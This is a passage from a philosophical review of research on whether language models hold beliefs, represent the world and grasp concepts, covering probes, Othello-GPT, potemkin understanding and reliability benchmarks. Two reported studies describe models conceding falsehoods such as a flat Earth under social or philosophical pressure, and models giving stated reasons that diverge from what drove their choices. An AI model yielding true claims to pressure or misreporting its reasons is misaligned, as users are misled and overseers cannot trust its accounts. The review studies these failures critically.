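where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The list w picks out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further h lies along it, the more confidently the probe classifies the sentence as true. The probe never receives the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to looking at a brain scan of someone considering a claim and working out from the scan alone whether they believe it.

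A probe can classify sentences accurately without detecting anything like belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built truth probes that were very accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the test sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes may have been detecting something like whether the names in a sentence belong together, which is true of both the original sentence about Paris and its negation.

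Adding negations is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers can only train a probe on sentences whose truth or falsity is beyond dispute, and nearly all the true ones are also widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected what most people believe would do just as well on these sentences, but it would fail on questions that most people get wrong.

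A probe may also pick up information that the model never uses. An X-ray of a girl's hand shows roughly how old she is, but she doesn't use her bones to work out her age when someone asks. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the output changes as expected.

### Four conditions for a belief

Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains tomorrow than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside it for a state that functions as a belief. They set four conditions for such a state. The table applies them to the sentence "Umbrellas keep people dry".

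| Condition | What it requires | How one could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state usually marks settled truths as true and settled falsehoods as false | The probe classifies the sentence as true, and does equally well on other obvious truths and falsehoods |
| Coherence | The readings respect logic and do not depend on the wording | The probe classifies "Umbrellas do not keep people dry" as false, and a paraphrase of the original as true |
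| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | A probe trained on sentences about cities also gets this sentence right |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | When researchers push the state towards "false", the model's advice about rainy weather gets worse |

For the last condition, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. If it recommends the newspaper after the state is changed, that is evidence that it had been relying on that state.

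All four conditions come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that any model meets them. The early probes did well on accuracy and badly on coherence. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found directions that seem to meet the condition of use to some extent, because altering the activations along them changed whether the models classified simple statements as true or false. But the direction that separated true from false sometimes differed between positive and negative statements about the same cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity.

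Uniformity is probably too strong a requirement for having beliefs at all, since nobody has found one pattern of brain activity that marks every sentence a person believes. Herrmann and Levinstein partly accept this. They say a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, and they defend uniformity mainly because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs about questions whose answers the researchers don't already know. A model that isn't uniform might therefore still have beliefs, but we would have a hard time finding out what they are.

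### Models of the world

Goldstein and Levinstein begin with the more basic question of whether anything inside a model represents the world. They take five conditions from existing theories of mental representation. The internal states must carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Their structure must mirror the structure of what they represent, and they must come from a process that selected them for the job, as evolution selected the toad's responses to small dark moving things. They argue that language models meet all five to some degree.

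Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The model learned to produce legal moves without being given the rules or told that there was a board. Probes could predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. A probe might have computed the board itself from traces of the move list, so the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board. The model's predictions then changed to moves that were legal on the new board, even when no legal game could have reached it. In another test, they removed from the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model played those games just as well.

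Othello-GPT's competence was statistical in origin, since it learned only to predict the next move. But it developed a representation of the board, which never appeared as such in its training data, so calling its competence "only statistical" is at least misleading. However, Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and its moves are a sort of language in which illegal moves are ungrammatical. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that tracking an Othello board does not show an understanding of physical causes.

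The evidence from larger models is less complete. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could use the activations of Llama-2 models trained only on text to place cities and landmarks on a map and events on a timeline. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples of names for reds matched to the numerical codes that computers use for colours, and it could then match names for blues too. This is hard to explain by memorisation of the examples, which included no blues, and suggests that GPT-3 had learned from text how colours relate to one another.

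Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tested something closer to common sense about causes, using sentences about four kinds of events. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because a day is not the sort of thing that could chill a drink. People distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones even though, as *Shades of Zero* (2025) reports, they rate both as having almost no chance of happening.

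The team wanted to know whether a model represents these categories or only how likely strings of words are. They took pairs of sentences that differed in category, such as a probable and an impossible one, subtracted the activations for one from the activations for the other, and averaged the differences to get a direction. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction. They compared this method with checking which sentence the model gave a higher probability.

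In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions distinguished every pair of categories tested on new datasets at least as well as the text probabilities did. The advantage held for sentences designed to mislead a system that relies on word association. In one pair of sentences, either a microscope or a traveller funded the scientific research. "Microscope" is more closely associated with "research", but only a traveller can fund anything. Directions that the team found using breaches of physical law also helped to identify biological impossibilities, such as a person about to be born with two wings. People also tended to disagree about the sentences that fell between categories inside the models.

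The distinction between improbable and impossible events emerged last in training, and young children find it hard too. The directions did much worse in models below two billion parameters. The evidence that these directions influence what a model writes is preliminary. The largest model tested had only 13 billion parameters, so we can't infer from the experiment how well today's leading models draw these distinctions. The results are still evidence against the idea that language models judge what could happen only by how often words go together. But a model could sort events correctly without representing why fire can't chill a drink.

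Good predictions can also come from a badly wrong picture of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models gave valid directions nearly all the time, but when the researchers reconstructed the map those directions implied, it contained streets that do not and could not exist. After they closed 1% of the streets, one model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%, whereas a driver who knew the city would have taken a detour.

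Later work, which Goldstein and Levinstein also report, suggests that even Othello-GPT gets from the board to its next move by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models do have representations, but that these may be extremely complex and sensitive to context. A sceptic can fairly object that this is a weaker claim than the phrase "world model" suggests. Still, a representation can be partly wrong and remain usable, as when people navigate their own cities with mental maps that contain mistakes.

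### Whether text can connect words to the world

Some sceptics think that no experiment of this kind could show that a text-only model represents the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages by undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns so well that it can imitate either of them. Then one islander invents a catapult and writes to the other about it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not understand this message, because it has never seen a catapult or anything else on the islands. They think a language model is in the same position with everything it writes about.

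Goldstein and Levinstein reply that causes can connect words to things indirectly. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing causes the model to have the activations it does. The thing represented doesn't even have to be among the causes. A barometer can represent a coming storm, though a drop in pressure causes both the storm and the needle's movement. They don't have a firm view about what the octopus could represent, but they point out that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce such messages, much as scientists do about particles too small to see.

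The first of these replies seems the strongest. Everyone alive today knows of Napoleon only through texts, pictures and objects that other people left, yet historians have beliefs about him. The sceptic can answer that historians have seen other people, horses and cannons, which helps them understand what they read about Waterloo. A text-only model lacks that experience, which may explain why its grasp of physical things would be poorer, but this doesn't obviously prevent it from having any beliefs about them.

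Goldstein and Levinstein also call the objection fragile, because it depends on models processing only text, and many no longer do. GPT-4o and Gemini, for example, also process images, using the same basic design. An agent that edits a file and reads the resulting error message also has a causal connection to the file that doesn't depend on anyone else's description. If the lack of such connections was the whole problem, developers have already begun to fix it.

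### Whether the beliefs hold up and guide choices

People don't usually abandon a belief because someone frowns at it. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, separate how strongly a model supports a claim from how well that support survives alongside the other things it accepts. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile. For a claim P that the model believes, they define stability as

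γ(P) = (number of statements x for which P(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x ranges over the other statements that the model does not disbelieve, P(P | x) is the support for P given x, and t is the lowest level of support that counts as belief. If the support for P stays above t for 88 out of 100 such statements, P's stability is 0.88. A probe estimates this support from sentences of the form "Given x, P".

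They measured this in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Average stability was typically about 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The probe's estimates rarely obeyed the laws of probability exactly, but adjusting each by roughly 1.5 to 6 percentage points was typically enough to make them do so. These estimates were much more coherent than those of the early truth probes.

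Then they paired beliefs that had equal support but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The model's confidence in its first answer moved more for the less stable belief in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the confidence interval included zero. The measure also counts a rise in confidence as movement. So stability inside the model seems only weakly connected to how it behaves under challenge.

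Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, put models under much more pressure. They chose five claims that hardly anyone would give up: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They argued against each claim in five fresh conversations with each of 16 models, eight available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. They appealed to friendship, argued that a system trained on text can't really know anything, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised its way of arguing, but offered no evidence against the claims themselves.

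Every model gave in on at least one path. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to trust were often enough. DeepSeek Reasoner declared that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". Several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals but eventually gave in to philosophical arguments. They first conceded that they could not independently verify their own reasoning, then withdrew the particular claim.

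Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it accepted the falsehood or suspended judgment in even one of the five conversations. The results therefore show that these failures happen but not how often. They also did not put the same arguments to people. A first-year philosophy student may agree in a seminar that she can't be certain the Earth is round, or even that she has hands, and then go on using her hands as usual. We don't conclude that she lost the belief and got it back, because we judge what she believes by what she does outside the seminar. In these conversations, the models could only talk. Sokol and colleagues suggest probing a model's internal states when it gives way, which could show whether its belief changed or only its words.

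Choices offer another kind of evidence. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave models pairs of options to choose between, such as two drugs that each had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on everything. They used four families of models, with and without extended reasoning, and fitted an equation to the choices each one made on 400 problems:

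log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is A's advantage over B on one attribute, and each β is the weight the model appears to give that attribute. On 100 new problems, the equation predicted the choice 80.4% of the time. A rule that weighted all four attributes equally did 11% worse. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute such as the symmetry of the packaging, models almost never named it as their main reason.

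So the choices were orderly, and the same pattern held in new cases. Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that having a belief means having stable patterns of behaviour. Giving safety a large weight seems more like a preference than a belief, but the two are hard to separate here because the prompt asked for the drug with the better outcome for patients over five years. A model that favours the safer drug behaves as if it believed that safety matters most for that outcome.

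Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of agents even more suggestive. A coding agent divides a task into parts, edits several files, runs tests and changes its plan when a test fails. It is natural to explain this by what the agent believes about the program and what it is trying to achieve. But they leave open whether models have beliefs in the full sense, which they think requires stable dispositions to act. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt, many agents begin each session without memory of earlier ones, and small changes in wording can change what they do. They consider treating each conversation as a separate believer. That would explain how a model could believe different things on different days, but it would not help someone who relied on the model across conversations.

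### Prediction and indifference to the truth

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned that words like "believes" and "knows" lead people to expect human abilities where there may be none. He denies that a bare model really knows anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein quote this and reply, as Millière and Buckner do, that a training objective doesn't show how a system meets it. A model could predict what people write partly by keeping track of what is true, just as a model predicting tide tables would do better if it worked out where the Moon was.

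This reply does not undermine Shanahan's advice about language. Shanahan also denies beliefs specifically to the bare model, and thinks that talk of belief becomes more appropriate as developers connect models to tools, cameras and robots. The two sides nearly agree on that point.

A related charge is that models produce bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who cares enough about the truth to hide it, a bullshitter says whatever serves their purpose without caring whether it is true. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, argues that language models bullshit even when they are right. On this view, a model that correctly names the capital of Canada has only predicted likely words, and nothing in it could care about the answer.

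However, it is odd to accuse a model of indifference if nothing in it could care. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature either, and no one calls its readings bullshit. Users need a model's answers to depend on the facts, and Landes provides a good test of this. Suppose a friend who has no idea how long he slept tells you three hours, because that sounds impressively low. You can't infer from this how long he slept. But you can infer a great deal about the capital of Canada from a good model's answer, since it would almost certainly have been different if another city had been the capital for the past century.

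The charge is stronger where a model's answers do not depend on the facts, as when it makes up a plausible legal precedent. Landes advises using models for things one can check, such as whether code runs or whether a moral argument is any good. That advice is sensible for cases like made-up precedents, whether or not one accepts the general charge.

### Answers and the reasons given for them

A juror might hear conclusive evidence that a defendant is guilty but believe he is guilty only because she dislikes his face. She has good reasons for her belief, but she doesn't hold it for those reasons. Philosophers call the missing link between her belief and those reasons the basing relation, and most think that a belief without it is not properly justified, even if it is true. A sceptic could therefore accept that models have beliefs but deny that they know anything, by arguing that their beliefs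 are never based on the reasons they give. Chacón Sartori similarly holds that giving a coherent and correct explanation is not enough for understanding unless the system also acts on it.

Freedman and Toni's experiment provides some of the best evidence for this objection. They asked each model which attribute mattered most to its choice, and compared its answer with the attribute that contributed most according to their equation. The two matched only 61.0% of the time. In some of the mismatches, two attributes mattered about equally. A related measure of disagreement was 42% in the closest cases and 11% when one attribute was clearly ahead.

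But when the equation and the model disagreed about what drove the choice, the model might have been right. Freedman and Toni checked this in 314 such cases. Removing the attribute that the equation had picked changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute that the model had named. The equation was usually the better guide to what the model would do, although the model's stated reason still mattered in many cases.

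People make the same kind of mistake. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position. We don't conclude from this that people never believe anything for a reason.

The objection also conflates whether a belief has a basis with whether the believer can report that basis. The models in Freedman and Toni's experiment did base their choices on the attributes, because otherwise the equation could not have predicted those choices so well. Claude's answer about the state containing Dallas was based on its representation of Texas, since changing that representation changed the answer. But these systems often can't give a reliable account of their own reasons. A doctor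 who wants to know why a model recommended one drug over another would therefore learn more by changing the safety rating and asking for a new recommendation than by asking the model to explain the first.

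## Defining a concept and using it

Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that a language model's competence fails when the context changes. A modest test is to keep the subject the same and change only the task, for example from explaining what a haiku is to writing one. If a model fails at the new task, there is little reason to expect it to apply the concept in an unfamiliar subject.

### What having a concept involves

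Someone who has the concept of a haiku can usually define it as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, tell haikus from other poems, write one, and repair one whose middle line is a syllable short. People sometimes have one of these abilities without the others. Most English speakers use "the" correctly but couldn't state the rules for it, and many students can recite a definition that they can't apply. But in people the abilities go together often enough that a teacher can test one or two and assume the others.

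*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) explains why this shortcut is attractive. We could judge a doctor's skill at diagnosis by following her patients for years, but asking her to explain a principle or work through a difficult case takes only a few minutes. The shortcut is imperfect, since someone can get full marks in an exam without understanding the subject. It works as well as it does because of the kinds of mistakes people tend to make, and models may make different ones.

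### Why an exam for people may mislead us about models

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this worry into a formal argument. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that might be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set of interpretations that people might hold, right or wrong, is F_h.

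In principle there are a huge number of ways to misunderstand a concept, since even ten poems can be sorted into haikus and others in 1,024 ways. People use very few of them. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will give the wrong definition, and every haiku she writes will be wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to expose her. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions S a keystone set if it is a minimal set for which the following holds:

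if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, any person who gets all the keystone questions right has understood the concept. A good exam consists of such questions.

Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models might have. If F_l includes some that no person would hold, a model could answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong about other cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that were only façades. They conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if F_l is the same as F_h. It would be enough for every interpretation in F_l to also be in F_h, but a model's exam results can't establish that either. So a model that passes the lawyer's exam may still not understand law as a lawyer does. *Position* (2025) goes further and recommends replacing human tests with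 ones designed for AI.

In one of their examples, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a poem whose four lines ended in "out", "frost", a blank and "lost", and asked it to fill the blank to fit the scheme. It chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no.

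### How often models misused concepts they could define

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to find out how common such cases are. They used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the Shakespearean sonnet and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model did so, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept in three other tasks.

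| Task | What the model had to do | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Decide whether an example falls under the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Producing | Write an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it does, or does not, fall under the concept | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives the wrong answer half the time, and the researchers wanted guessing to score 1, so they doubled the figure:

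0.275 / 0.5 = 0.55

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* doubles the error rate for classifying but not for producing or editing. Classifying therefore has the highest potemkin rate, even though the models made the fewest mistakes at it. A critical blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling makes the results look worse and harder to interpret. That is fair for classifying, but the post also halves the other two rates, which makes those results look better than they were.

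The researchers also tested whether the models had consistent but slightly wrong concepts or contradicted themselves. They asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its own text fell under the concept. Once we undo the doubling here too, GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, did so only 1.5% of the time.

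They also built a procedure that needs no human graders. It starts from a question in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If the model answers correctly, it writes five more questions that rely on the same concept, answers them, and then grades each answer in a separate query. The model also writes slightly wrong answers and grades those, because a model that marked every answer correct would otherwise get a perfect score.

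In one case, Claude correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but later did not agree with its own answer.

Across nine models, the potemkin rate by this method was 0.62, meaning that 31% of the grades differed from the expected grade. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because the method misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. But some of the mistakes it detects may have little to do with concepts. A model could understand compound interest and still make an arithmetic error, or fail to make an answer wrong when told to. The rate for o3-mini was 0.66, even though that model almost never disagreed with itself about its own examples, so the two procedures are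 probably measuring different things.

### Whether people would do better

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. One objection, made in the blog post, is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so the framework may be wrong about people too. The researchers reply that they examined the models' failures and found some that no human who understood the concept would produce. Their reply seems right about the rhyme but is less convincing for psychological biases, where the examples to classify came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum for people who wonder whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists labelled the posts, but two people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree about whether a stranger's post illustrates it.

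Comparisons between language models and people can also mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

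The researchers also chose the 32 concepts by hand, so the rates might be quite different for others. But the gap between reciting a definition and using the concept appears elsewhere too. *CORE* (2025) looked at mathematics exercises that GPT-4o had failed because of conceptual errors. When asked afterwards to describe the concept involved, such as linear independence, GPT-4o usually did so correctly and thoroughly.

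### The same test on newer models

Much better models have replaced all seven of those that Mancoridis and colleagues tested. The closest thing to a replication on recent ones is by Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*. They used ARC puzzles, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, for example, the position of the grey cell in each row determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to do five more things with each rule:

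- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five pairs of grids follow it
- produce a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid

On 400 public puzzles, the three models named above solved 84% to 89% in the ordinary way. All five models scored much lower, from 21% to 58%, when they had to pass all five extra tasks. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

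Part of this drop occurs because failing any one of the five tasks fails the whole puzzle. If a model passed each task 85% of the time and its failures were unrelated, it would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than this calculation predicts from their scores on the separate tasks, because their failures tended to fall on the same puzzles.

Beger and colleagues also looked at cases where a model had written a correct program but made a mistake in another task. On the public puzzles, its wrong answer contradicted its own program 79% of the time, so most of these mistakes can't be explained by the model faithfully following a slightly different rule. The figure doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen, and a fully correct program would contradict every wrong answer.

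These results show that the gap did not disappear with the models of 2025. However, each task took place in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again each time, whereas a person would remember the rule she had written down. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were the same, so its success on a given puzzle varied a lot between attempts. The researchers also mostly used low reasoning settings to save money. They did not run a formal study with people, and only required that at least one team member who had not written a new puzzle could solve it in the ordinary way.

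### Simple questions, answered every time

*Humanity's First Exam*, the November 2026 test with the question about steaming coffee mugs, measures whether models can be relied on to use very ordinary abilities, not whether they can give definitions. Kelly and colleagues started from popular social media posts that showed leading models making elementary mistakes. After a pilot with 500 questions, they identified 23 abilities, such as counting objects and following a rule exactly, and wrote new questions for each.

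Humanity's First Exam includes only questions that at least one of five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question also had to be easy to explain and easy for people without expertise to answer, and a failure had to look absurd. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related questions. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), Google is keeping 432 of them private, partly to keep them out of training data.

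The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When one success in repeated attempts was enough, they passed 100% of the families of question variants. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly every time, they passed an average of 85.8% of families, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

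Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had already failed, so we can't infer from this that a leading model gets 2% to 4% of everyday questions wrong. The gap between the two standards is more informative. Someone who sees a model succeed once at a task learns much less than they might think about whether it will succeed tomorrow on a slightly different version.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Images appear in 58% of the questions, so the errors are concentrated in vision, but less than the 73% might suggest. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

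This limits what we can learn about concepts from the exam. A model that miscounts the mugs without steam probably knows what mugs and steam are, just as a man without his glasses still knows what a bus is when he fails to see one coming. A tester could check by describing each mug in words and asking the question again. If the model then gave the right number, the problem was in how it processed the picture, though having that model inspect machine parts would still be a bad idea.

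### A missing concept or a slip

Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail these questions because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently. The perfect scores with repeated attempts suggest inconsistency. But a single success is weak evidence when the answer is a small number that a model could guess.

Cognitive scientists discuss such cases in people using Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because she is anxious, and another who knows nothing may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers who study language models readily accept that a model can perform well without competence, but seldom consider that it can perform badly despite having it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against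 the related double standard of excusing people's mistakes as slips but treating a model's as proof that it lacks the ability.

Models don't get anxious, so their slips need another explanation, and Millière and Rathkopf suggest three. First, the test may demand something besides the ability in question. For example, some models give a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied" but do worse when asked which sentence is better English. Second, the model may have too little computation available, like a student who has to solve a problem in her head but could do it easily on paper. Third, one process inside the network may interfere with another. For example, small networks trained on clock arithmetic have developed a general method for adding numbers while answers they had memorised earlier still interfered with it.

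Such explanations are only useful if we can test them. Otherwise, a defender of models could excuse any failure. One test is to give the model more time. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the order of the two people at the ends of the line. They then reworded some of the statements without changing the facts, for example to "Bob is behind Amy". With up to 1,024 people in the line, GPT-5.4 was right about the original lists 77.1% of the time without reasoning first and 99.9% of the time with a lot of reasoning. It seems to have had an ability that it couldn't fully use without reasoning. But with 2,048 people, even with a lot of reasoning, it was right 94.0% of the time on the original lists and only 65.0% on the reworded ones. A person who understood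 "in front of" might also lose her place in a list that long, and Jiang and Zhai caution that failures like these don't reveal their internal cause.

Another test is to remind the model of something it seems to know already. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) uses stories to test whether a model can recognise what a character believes and also predict what the character will do. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone off. A model might recognise that she doesn't know this but still predict that she will put the carton back. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, recognised the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, much worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. When the prompt reminded it of the character's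 state of mind, it got 63.2% right.

A reminder that helps this much is evidence that the model had failed to use something it knew. But 63.2% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model probably lacked something else as well. *KLEAR* (2026) found a similar mixture with a Korean-language test that kept the required knowledge the same while making it harder to apply. As the questions got harder, misapplied knowledge rose from 37.3% to 76.9% of three Korean models' errors. Supplying the relevant knowledge fixed most of the errors at the middle level of difficulty, but at the highest level the models' accuracy still ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%.

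More reasoning doesn't always help. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of them deliberately falsified. In 78 cases, two reasoning models both accepted a falsified definition that at least one simpler model had rejected. One described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but left out that the primary component must be the one that failed. The paper suggests that the reasoning models knew enough to fill in the missing words. Human proofreaders often make the same mistake, and we don't usually take it as evidence that they can't read.

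The failed rhyme seems more likely to be a slip than a sign of a missing concept. GPT-4o knew the scheme and knew that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. "Soft" has nearly the same vowel sound as "frost" and "lost", so the model may have matched the wrong lines. A person filling the blank would probably try a few words and check them against the first line, but GPT-4o had to produce a word without a separate reasoning stage for trying some out.

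We can't extend this verdict to every potemkin, and there may be no sharp line between the two diagnoses. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By that definition, a model that often fails under good conditions doesn't fully have the capability, even if each failure looks like a slip.

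A slip and a missing concept can produce the same wrong answer, but they need different remedies. More time, a reminder or a second look may prevent a slip. None of these will help a model that lacks the concept, and asking it to check its own work could make matters worse if it confidently approves the mistake. GPT-4o could have caught its bad rhyme, because it gave the right answer when asked about the two words. But a user has to think to ask, or build the check into the system beforehand.

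## Carrying a concept from one domain to another

The tests that exposed potemkins changed the task and kept the subject the same. Sceptics who say that a model's competence fails when the context changes usually mean something broader, that the model lacks what psychologists call transfer, the ability to use in one context what was learned in another. But a context can change in several ways, and a model may cope with one kind of change and fail at another.

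### One problem and three changes

Suppose a meeting starts at 9 o'clock and lasts four hours. To find out when it ends, we add the starting time s to the length d. If the total is more than n, the number of hours on the clock, we subtract n:

end = s + d − n = 9 + 4 − 12 = 1

| What changes | The problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A meeting starts at 9 o'clock and lasts four hours. When does it end? | 1 o'clock |
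| The wording | Ana, who is 41, opens a four-hour meeting at nine. When can everyone leave? | 1 o'clock |
| The subject | A course starts in mid-September and lasts four months. In which month does it end? | January |
| The rule | On a planet whose clocks have ten hours, a meeting starts at 9 o'clock and lasts four hours. When does it end? | 3 o'clock |

Ana's age is irrelevant, so the new wording doesn't change the calculation. The question about the course needs the same calculation, but the solver has to see that months repeat in a cycle, as hours do. The ten-hour clock question keeps the familiar subject but changes n, so someone who calculates out of habit will still answer "1 o'clock".

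### New wording

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, into templates so that a program could change the names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, although the drop for GPT-4o was tiny. Adding irrelevant remarks reduced accuracy much more, by up to 65%, and by 17.5% even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. For example, one problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

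Schoolchildren make the same mistake. When French researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age, many gave a number. They had learned that every number in a school problem is there to be used. A model trained on thousands of such problems may have picked up the same habit. That is a fault, but it doesn't show that the model has no concept of subtraction.

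Small open models now solve most of the original problems. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* that Qwen3-8B solved over 92% of them without worked examples. This is weak evidence of how well models handle altered problems, because the originals have been online for years and models may have trained on them. Stronger models can still have trouble with wording, as GPT-5.4 did in Jiang and Zhai's test with 2,048 people in a line, though few everyday questions are that long.

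### New subject, same structure

A model could answer the question about the meeting and the question about the course by two unrelated routes. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, looked inside the small model Llama-3.1-8B to see whether it does. Their prompts said that a conference ran from one month to another, for example from January to March, and that this was the same length of time as from May to a month that the model had to supply. If A, B and C are the three months in the prompt, the answer is

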